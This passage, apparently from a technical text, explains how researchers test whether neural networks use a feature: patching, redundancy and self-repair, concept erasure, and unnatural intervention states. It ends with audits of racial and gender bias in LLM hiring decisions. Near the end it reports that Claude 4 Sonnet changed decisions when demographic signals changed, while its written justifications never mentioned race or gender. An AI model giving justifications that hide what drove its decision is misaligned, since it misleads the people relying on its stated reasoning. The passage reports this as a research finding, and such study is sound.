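Later studies extended the analysis to other models and found the important units in different layers. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) traced gender bias in GPT2-XL and GPT-J mainly to the lowest MLP layers, which process each word's position separately. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of biased heads and neurons mostly find them in the top layers, but in some models find them in both the top and bottom layers. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces internal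 values at every layer of models that handle both images and text.

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods, since not all of these studies use patching. One study described in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* scored heads with a test of statistical association. Even within the original study, the effects in BERT-large looked concentrated or spread out depending on how the researchers scored the model's answers.

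### Two routes that cancel

The tag's total effect on one image is the result of a swap test. The test's two ordinary runs show whether the score depends on the tag for that image, and no internal measurement can change that result. Indirect effects show which units carry the tag's influence, and they can be large even when the total effect is zero.

Consider a network with two units that both copy the tag, u₁ = t and u₂ = t, and the score

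s + 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

On every image, adding the tag raises the score by 0.4 through one unit and lowers it by 0.4 through the other. The total effect is zero, so the network satisfies strict non-use, as model A does. Yet a probe would find the tag in either unit, and patching either one would change the score.

In both this network and model B, the direct effect averages +0.4 and the indirect effect averages −0.4. To tell the two apart, the tester has to compute the total effect for each image before averaging.

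Whether the cancelling network "uses" the tag depends on why somebody is asking. If the worry is that a technician might attach the wrong tag, the answer is no, because no tag can change any score. The argument for yes resembles an old example that Pearl retells. A birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore varies with how likely women in a population are to become pregnant, while its direct biological effect stays the same, so Pearl considers the direct effect more useful. Each route in the network is likewise a real mechanism, and the total effect is zero only while the routes cancel.

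The balance stays the same in a fixed network, but developers often change networks after testing them. If further training reduced the weight on u₂ from 0.4 to 0.3, the tag would add 0.1 to every tagged image's score. If somebody deleted u₂ to make the network smaller, the tag would add 0.4. The original pass would not apply to the new model, so the tester would have to repeat the swap test.

Another part of the input can also switch one route off. Suppose the score is

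s + 0.4t − 0.4t(1 − r).

The two tag terms cancel when the rare flag r is 0, but only the first remains when r is 1. This is another way of writing model E, s + 0.4tr. A swap test misses this model's dependence on the tag unless the sample includes a flagged image. If a separate unit computes each term, patching reveals both routes on any unflagged image, so the tester knows to look for conditions under which they stop cancelling. But the network might compute tr in a single unit. That unit is 0 on every unflagged image, with or without the tag, so patching it on those images would reveal nothing.

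Sometimes the effects are meant to cancel, as in the hospital-invariant score s + 0.4(k − t). That score would stop being invariant if the tagged hospital bought a scanner with lower contrast.

Trained networks contain routes that partly oppose each other. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied language models completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Some attention heads raise the logit for "Mary" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), and later ones, called copy-suppression heads, lower it. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, suppression took away about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the model's final preference for "Mary" over "John". In the 12-billion-parameter version, it took away only 0.2 logits, or 5%.

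### Two units that carry the same information

Redundancy causes the opposite problem, where the output depends on the tag but patching one unit at a time can show no effect. Suppose two units again copy the tag, and the score is s + 0.4 max(u₁, u₂). On a tagged image, setting either unit to its untagged value leaves the other at 1, so the score doesn't change. Setting both to their untagged values lowers the score by 0.4. On an untagged image, setting just one unit to its tagged value raises the score by 0.4.

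The table compares this network with one that uses the minimum instead, and with the cancelling network.

| Patch | 0.4 max(u₁, u₂) | 0.4 min(u₁, u₂) | 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, untagged value in u₁ | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Tagged image, untagged value in u₂ | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Tagged image, untagged values in both | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Untagged image, tagged value in u₁ | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
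| Untagged image, tagged value in u₂ | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Untagged image, tagged values in both | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the maximum as an OR gate and the minimum as an AND gate. Patching the untagged value into the tagged run shows which units are necessary for the effect, but misses the units in an OR gate. Patching the tagged value into the untagged run shows which units are sufficient, but misses the units in an AND gate. They stress that neither result implies the other.

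Single-unit patches can miss the dependence even when run in both directions. Suppose three units copy the tag and the score adds 0.4 times their majority value. Changing one unit never changes the majority on tagged or untagged images, so every single-unit patch shows zero effect. The tester has to patch two units at once to detect the dependence, or three if five units copy the tag.

This kind of false pass can mislead a developer who wants to remove the dependence. In the network with the maximum, deleting u₁ leaves the tag's effect on the score unchanged, so a tester who looks only at that result may conclude that u₁ never carried the tag.

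### Units that seem to compensate

Later units in a trained network may change their behaviour when an earlier one fails, which is a less obvious form of redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found evidence of this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport Honus Wagner plays.

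One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The second was how far that logit fell when the researchers replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. They expected the replacement to lower the logit at least as much as removing the direct contribution would, because it might also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it lowered the logit less.

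The difference arose because later layers compensated. Replacing the output of one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes.

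Researchers had suspected that networks learn to compensate because of *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off units. This model was trained without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a toy model. An input u sets a unit x = u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u).

- *Erasure*: f = −x. The output is always 0.
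- *Self-repair*: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u in a normal run, and it is still u when the tester sets x to 0.

Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged with both erasure and self-repair, although the output depends completely on u with self-repair and not at all with erasure. A swap test distinguishes the two cases because it changes the input u.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined how individual heads in GPT-2 small compensate when others are removed, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads are mainly responsible for the model writing "Mary". Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When the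 researchers removed the three main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups was sustaining the answer.

They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit under any score that measures units one at a time in the intact network. They therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads present and again without them, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The main heads must be known in advance. When the researchers started from wrong sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%.

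### Backup or counterweight

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later units always oppose an earlier one, and that this opposition disappears when the earlier unit is removed. On this account, apparent self-repair comes from the loss of that opposition rather than from a reaction to damage.

Two small networks show why this matters to a tester. In both, a first unit adds 0.4 to the score when the tag is present.

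- In the *counterweight* network, a second unit always subtracts 70% of whatever the first contributes. The tag is worth 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.12. Deleting the first unit removes both contributions, so a tagged image loses 0.12.
- In the *backup* network, the second unit normally contributes nothing, but adds 0.28 if the tag is present and the first unit is silent. The tag is worth 0.4. Deleting the first unit costs 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.12.

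Both networks seem to repair 70% of the damage, and the deletion test gives the same result for both. But a swap test gives 0.12 for the counterweight network and 0.4 for the backup network.

Ahmad and colleagues changed units gradually to distinguish a fixed counterweight from a switch. They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values described by a dose λ, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. They measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose.

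A unit that switches on after damage should stay flat and then jump. For most units, the contribution instead followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant and γ is the strength of the coupling. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, it is a relay that passes the signal on. Of 81 later units, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 showed no significant coupling. The researchers fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at two others, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

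This is good evidence that much of the compensation in these models is gradual and reflects existing connections, but it leaves some room for other explanations. Ahmad and colleagues tested one task and read the answer at a single word. They selected later units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve could have predicted the responses equally well, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

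They also tested ten of the heads that handle the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Seven, all counterweights, followed a straight line, and the other three did not. Gong and colleagues held the backups fixed in their experiment, but this doesn't distinguish backups from counterweights, because holding a counterweight at its normal strength would also prevent the recovery.

Gupta and colleagues (November 2026) separately measured several responses to removing ten heads in GPT-2 XL. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and larger net contributions from other units supplied 0.51. Most of the remainder came from the final step that rescales the internal values. Weaker suppression therefore accounts for part of the recovery, but some of the other units could be counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' wider sense.

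Compensation also varies with model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M compensated fully, while the 12-billion-parameter version still lost about 0.38 logits. Deleting a unit may therefore have no visible effect in a small model but do harm in a larger one.

Compensation can also hide damage from milder changes. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, storing the weights of ten heads at very low precision, with deliberately poor settings, reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the model's preference for the right answer fell by only 0.54.

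### Damage that has little to do with content

If replacing a unit's value changes the output, the network may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that point. Kousar and Zia tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026). MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process parts of the image in sequence.

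They replaced each block's output with its average over a set of reference images and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 photos. As a control, they shifted the output by the same amount but shuffled the entries of the shift, so that it was unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision, the real replacement lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points per block. The control lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. The loss of accuracy from replacing one block was therefore a poor measure of what that block contributed.

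Comparison with the control can detect such contributions when they are larger. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only network, replacing a layer's output reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than the control did. But the control isn't always neutral. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it reduced performance by 10.1 points and the real replacement by only 1.4, probably because shuffling put large values where the network normally has small ones. Kousar and Zia also point out that replacing any one of MambaVision's blocks does so little damage that there is little room for a difference.

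The blocks' contributions became visible when many were replaced at once. Replacing all the attention blocks in the smallest MambaVision lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses, while the strictest shuffled control lowered it by 7.8 points. Across three sizes of the model, replacing all blocks of one type caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses. The evidence was weaker for pairs of blocks. Replacing both blocks did significantly more or less damage than the sum of the separate losses in only 9 of 66 pairs, and in three of the four strongest cases the control reproduced nearly all of the extra damage.

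A tester patching the tag's effect can use the same control by shuffling the list of differences between a layer's tagged and untagged values, adding it to the untagged values, and comparing the result with the real patch. If both move the score equally, the patch is weak evidence that the layer passes on information about the tag. This doesn't work for a single neuron, which has only one difference. Even an unshuffled patch can combine values that no real image would produce together, so its effect may not reflect how the model normally works.

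### What patching costs

Patching requires access to the model's internal values. A hospital with its own copy of an X-ray model has that access, but a customer who sends inputs to a company's server usually receives only the outputs.

It also requires matched pairs, as a swap test does. Pairs are harder to match in text, because the two versions should have the same number of tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) so that their positions correspond. Vig and colleagues made this easier by using only professions that GPT-2 treats as a single token.

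Patching a unit takes one extra run per pair of inputs and per direction. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, patching each head alone takes 144 runs in one direction, but patching every pair of heads takes 10,296 and every group of three takes 487,344. There are far more neurons, so Vig and colleagues added them in sets of 96. The two-stage method of Gong and colleagues avoids testing every combination and needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. However, it can find backups only for heads the tester has already identified.

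Quicker approximations estimate the effect of a patch from the slope of the output. They can fail where the slope at the current value is zero but a larger change would affect the output, as with the attribution score of the parabola.

Testing small networks takes little computing time. On one older graphics card, Kousar and Zia needed 14 minutes to test one block of the smallest MambaVision on 50,000 photos, including six controls, or just under three hours for all 12 blocks. At the speed they report, running only the real replacement, without the controls, would take a little over two hours for all 66 pairs.

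## Erasing the feature from the model's internal representation

In *erasure*, the tester edits the network's internal values so that a simple classifier can no longer predict the feature from them, then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the output changes. Unlike patching, erasure doesn't require two inputs that differ only in the feature. For some features no such pair exists. For example, nobody can turn a noun into a verb and leave the rest of the sentence as it was.

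Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the best-known version. For the hospital's tag, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on many images, and save the list of numbers that one layer computes for each.
2. Train a probe to predict the tag from these lists.
3. If the probe succeeds, edit the lists to remove the information it relied on.
4. Feed the edited lists to the remaining layers, and compare the outputs with the original ones.
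5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random edits of the same size.

Ordinary probing ends at step 2. The later steps test whether the rest of the network uses the information.

### The geometry of one projection

Suppose a layer of model A holds two numbers, s and t, so that each image is a point in a plane. To erase information along a direction w, the tester replaces each point h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / w·w) w.

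This slides every point parallel to w until it reaches the line through the origin at right angles to w. Differences along w disappear, and differences along the line remain. There are three common ways to choose what to remove:

- *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the property and uses its weights as w. After projecting, it trains a new classifier on what is left, and it continues until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.
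- *Mean projection* uses the difference between the average point with the property and the average point without it. If the property has many values, it removes one direction for each.
- *LEACE* calculates the edit in one step from the covariance between the layer's values and the property. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a set of stress tests for medical models, summarises its guarantee: afterwards, no linear classifier beats a constant guess. Strictly, this refers to the loss that standard training minimises, on the data used to fit the edit.

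The average tagged image in the running example is (0.8, 1) and the average untagged one is (0.2, 0), so mean projection removes the direction (0.6, 1). The table shows the effect on model A's score, which is the first number in each pair.

| Patients | Share of images | Original score | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, sick | 40% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Tagged, healthy | 10% | 0 | −0.44 | −0.3 |
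| Untagged, sick | 10% | 1 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Untagged, healthy | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both edits give tagged and untagged images the same average score, as intended. They also change the scores of a model that ignores the tag, because s and t are correlated.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They used INLP to remove six properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer. The words were visible in this experiment, so the unedited model predicted about 94% of them correctly.

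| Property removed | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11% | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13% | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 32% | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86% | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
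| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries well, but erasing information about them from the model's representation slightly improved word prediction. The probe for grammatical relations was the least accurate, yet erasing that information harmed word prediction the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero.

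Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship in general. The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, because INLP removed 738 directions for grammatical relations and only 22 for phrase ends. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since they show directly that a property can be readable even though the later computation does not need it.

BERT's errors also matched the information it had lost. When the words were hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

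The random removals in the last column are an *information control*, which measures the damage from deleting that many directions regardless of their content. A *selectivity control* checks whether the edit removed only the intended property. The researchers gave the true labels back to the model alongside the edited values and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so that edit had also destroyed other information.

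### Comparing the three methods

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with all three methods. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after targeted removal, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relations | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
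|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 9% / 5% | 15% / 5% | 73% / 90% |
| Mean projection | 79% / 94% | 65% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| LEACE | 87% / 94% | 71% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

In two of the three INLP tests, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so those tests give no evidence that BERT uses the property. BERT's last layer has 768 numbers per word, and INLP applied 779 and 765 projections in these two tests, so little information of any kind was left. In the original study, which used 585 projections instead of 765 to remove the 45 parts of speech, targeted removal did far more damage than random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to chance in how INLP trains its classifiers, so the result for a property can depend on the random seed.

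Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by less than half a percentage point, while targeted removal lowered it by between 4 and 29 points, so BERT does seem to use all three properties. But it depends on them much less than INLP suggested. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

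Mean projection and LEACE, the newer methods, also did better on the selectivity control. With the true labels returned, accuracy reached about 97% in every case for these methods, but only 87% and 92% for INLP on the two harder properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler, although a few extreme values can distort the averages it uses.

As another control, *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) shuffles the labels between inputs before fitting the edit. This measures the damage the fitting procedure does when there is no real relationship to find.

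### From "nothing changed" to "not used"

Suppose erasing the tag leaves a model's output unchanged. To conclude that the model does not use the tag, the tester has to assume three things:

1. The edit removed all the information about the tag from the values it changed.
2. The later layers could not get the information from anywhere else.
3. The measurement would have registered any effect.

Complete removal is doubtful because all three methods target only what a linear classifier can detect. In the table for model A, the four groups of patients still have four different values after either edit. A lookup table could therefore identify the tag from these values every time, and a later layer could learn to do the same.

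When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered much of the information, and linear probes on them were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, which used LEACE to erase information about the background behind photographed birds from a middle layer of an image network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a newly trained linear probe at that layer scored 0.59, but a non-linear one scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The network was still training with the erasure in place, so it could have learned to encode the background non-linearly, which a fixed model could not do.

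A property may also never have been linearly readable. Elazar and colleagues argue that a model cannot be using information that a probe recovers no better than chance. Model B is a counterexample, because a probe can't read the tag from t XOR g. In a sample where disease is equally common at both hospitals, s doesn't reveal the tag either, so there is nothing to erase and model B passes.

The assumption that the model has no other source of information about the feature fails if the tester edits the wrong layer. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, but earlier layers may already have used them. When the words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the fifth to seventh of BERT's 12 layers, though the loss for phrase starts was small.

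Erasure also fails if the network keeps another copy of the feature. A language model stores separate values for each position in the text, and later layers can combine them. Elazar and colleagues did not edit the special markers that BERT adds to a sentence, so those positions could in principle have carried some of the erased information. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that editing every position of one layer prevents this, because in a standard network the output then depends on the input only through the edited values. Otherwise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns, redundant copies or other pathways may preserve the behaviour. Backup units that respond when another unit fails may also preserve it.

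Finally, the measurement can be too coarse to detect an effect. LEACE moved each of model A's scores by 0.3 but changed no diagnosis at a cut-off of 0.5. Because of this problem, Elazar and colleagues also measured how much the probabilities of all possible words changed. Removing phrase-boundary information changed these probabilities no more than random removal did.

### When erasure changes a model that ignores the feature

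Mean projection lowers model A's accuracy from 100% to 60% at a cut-off of 0.5, even though model A ignores the tag. Accuracy falls because every sick patient from the tagged hospital now scores below the cut-off. Model A's score is a linear function of the layer, so when the edit makes the two groups' average activations equal, it also makes their average scores equal. Those scores averaged 0.8 and 0.2 before the edit, which can only equalise them by damaging the information about the disease.

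Neither standard control would catch this. In a real layer with hundreds of numbers, removing one random direction would hardly affect the score, so the targeted edit would look much more harmful. If the tester gave the true tag back, a retrained final step could compute s from the edited values, and accuracy would return to 100%. The tester would wrongly conclude that the missing tag had caused the errors. Elazar and colleagues do warn that their classifiers can rely on anything that correlates with the property.

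One solution is to fit the edit on a sample in which disease is equally common at both hospitals. The two averages then differ only in t, so the edit leaves s unchanged and model A passes. A model that computes s + 0.4t from the same layer still correctly fails.

Balancing does not help when the feature has a proxy. If a layer of model D holds s and the contrast k, erasing the tag also deletes k, because k always equals the tag. The score then changes even though model D never uses the tag itself. Erasure removes information from wherever it is stored, so it is better suited to testing whether a model depends on the hospital than whether it depends on one particular mark in the image.

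What the edited value is supposed to represent also matters. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to properties that can be absent, such as a symptom. It treats erasure as ill-defined for properties such as gender or occupation, where a change replaces one real value with another.

### States that no input produces

After mean projection, some of model A's images have an s of −0.44, although s is always 0 or 1 in real images. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, −s). It outputs 0 on every real image but 0.44 on these edited ones. The model's output may then change for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

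Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such a part of a network a *hidden pathway*. It can be a unit, a direction or a small circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an edit and influences the output. Their example has a layer with four numbers (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
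- u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "class A" if the units' activations sum to more than zero. Natural inputs of class A give the layer (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate only u₁ or only u₂. Natural inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units.

A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the two classes' average states, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as a researcher would hope. But u₁ and u₂ are both zero. The whole score comes from u₃, which no natural input ever activates. (The other class B state also flips, but through u₁, which class A does use.)

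Moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states removes the effect. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. However, the mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not a natural state either.

Unnatural states are common. If a layer's natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, √2 r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates produces points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three popular methods, including adding average differences, produce unnatural states in practice.

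Many of these states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, an edit v with Wv = 0 does not change the result. An edit is harmful (the paper's term is *pernicious*) if it activates a hidden pathway or creates a *dormant change*, which affects the output only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the edited state gives class A until a number supplied by the context passes 0.75, and then gives class C. Natural states never give class C while that number is below 1.

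An edit that acts through a hidden pathway may not matter to a developer who only wants to control the output, but it undermines any claim about what the model uses on real inputs.

The proposed remedy applies to methods that train their edits, such as *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the direction along which to patch. During training, a penalty pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing the edit's success rate. Grant and colleagues say that this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful edits from harmless ones.

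Later evidence suggests that distance from natural states is a poor warning sign of a misleading edit. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful edits depended on those pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying these misleading edits, because they tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

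A more successful test forced later neurons back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unnatural.

### The dispute over dormant routes

Patching part of a layer can change a model's score even when patching the whole layer would not. Suppose a layer holds u, which equals the tag but is not used later in the model, and d, which is 0 on every real image. The score is s + d, where s does not depend on u or d. A tester patches along the diagonal between u and d, from a tagged image into an untagged one. The two images differ by 1 in u and by 0 in d, so the patch adds 0.5 to each. The score rises by 0.5, so the tester seems to have found where the model uses the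 tag. But copying both values in full would leave d at 0 and the score unchanged.

Makelov and co-workers showed that partial patches can succeed through dormant routes like d. Wu and co-workers disputed how often this happens. They also replied that including directions that later layers ignore doesn't necessarily make an edit wrong, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

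Liu and Chen's results give each side some support. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen also kept DAS from using its usual direction or the layer's main direction of variation. In one model, DAS still succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the task, and none of those 2,232 successes depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. This fits Wu and co-workers' view that real information is spread over many directions.

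However, when hidden pathways existed, DAS often found them. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these pushed neurons outside their ranges. In another unmodified model, about 30% of the restricted successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. The low figures may also be too low, because the check caught at most 2.6% of misleading edits when every neuron stayed within its range.

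Sutter and colleagues argue that the route does not have to be dormant. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A patch along the diagonal between this neuron and the direction that controls the choice between "is" and "are" would make gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural. They report finding similar false features in trained models.

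A tester can check for this by comparing the partial patch with a patch of the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example above, the other diagonal lowers the score by 0.5, which cancels the first effect. In a small language model judging film reviews, patching a learned direction in the last layer moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire input. DAS normally trains its direction to produce as large an effect as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of a full swap, most of the excess disappeared.

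### What erasure costs

Like patching, erasure requires access to the model's internal values. It needs a label for each example, but no edited images or matched pairs. Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 words to fit each removal. Mean projection needs only one average per value of the property, LEACE needs somewhat more computation, and INLP may have to train dozens of classifiers. Running the remaining layers on the edited values takes less computation than a full run of the model. Testing every layer multiplies this work by the number of layers, and each layer needs its own random controls.

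## What a passed test says about inputs that were not tried

Swaps, removals, patches and erasures give results only for the inputs that the tester ran. A developer who says that a model ignores the tag usually means on untried inputs too, because the model will have to process those later. Whether a pass applies to them depends on how the tester chose the inputs. A random sample supports a statistical claim about inputs from the same source. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but so far only for small networks.

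### Name swaps in more realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that show no bias on a simple prompt also show none on a realistic one. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names to signal a different race or gender, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average over the four. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old.

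With the simple prompt, the models invited Black and White candidates at nearly the same rates, with gaps of at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps across all the settings were 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points for particular combinations. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

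The details also interacted in ways that would be hard to guess. When the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases from Meta's careers page that praise diversity left the gap about the same size, so they don't seem to explain its direction.

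Model E behaves the same way, because its score, s + 0.4tr, depends on the tag only when the rare flag r is present. The company description corresponds to that flag. Swapping names in thousands more CVs under the simple prompt would not have revealed the problem.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications, even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

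In another test, Karvonen and Marks made the CVs anonymous and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White with broadly similar standing and location (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompts included Meta's details, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The college is a proxy for race, much as the contrast is a proxy for the tag in model D, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that it may also signal prestige or other things.

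Their best evidence that race was involved comes from editing the open models' internal values with a variant of mean projection. At every layer, the edit moves each word's position along the direction separating two groups to the midpoint between those groups. Although they found these directions using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, in which names or explicit statements signalled race and gender, the edit still shrank the gap between the colleges.

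The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all the tests, and usually to below 1, so it carried over to new prompts much better than the instructions did. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 model. The 2.5-point figure still applies only to the settings that the researchers tried, which typically lacked a detailed job description.

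### Hiring audits from 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for real jobs. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 points more often. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. These later gaps run in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, but are smaller. The prompts named the firm, the job and the place, but did not describe the firm's culture or ask the model to be selective.

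For GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, the average gap was 0.14 points, indistinguishable from zero. Yet the model gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), favouring the White-sounding name in 871 and the Black-sounding name in 904. The model may react to names in both directions, like model B, or its answers may vary at random. Hosted models can still vary with random sampling turned off, as it was here, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs that would separate the two explanations.

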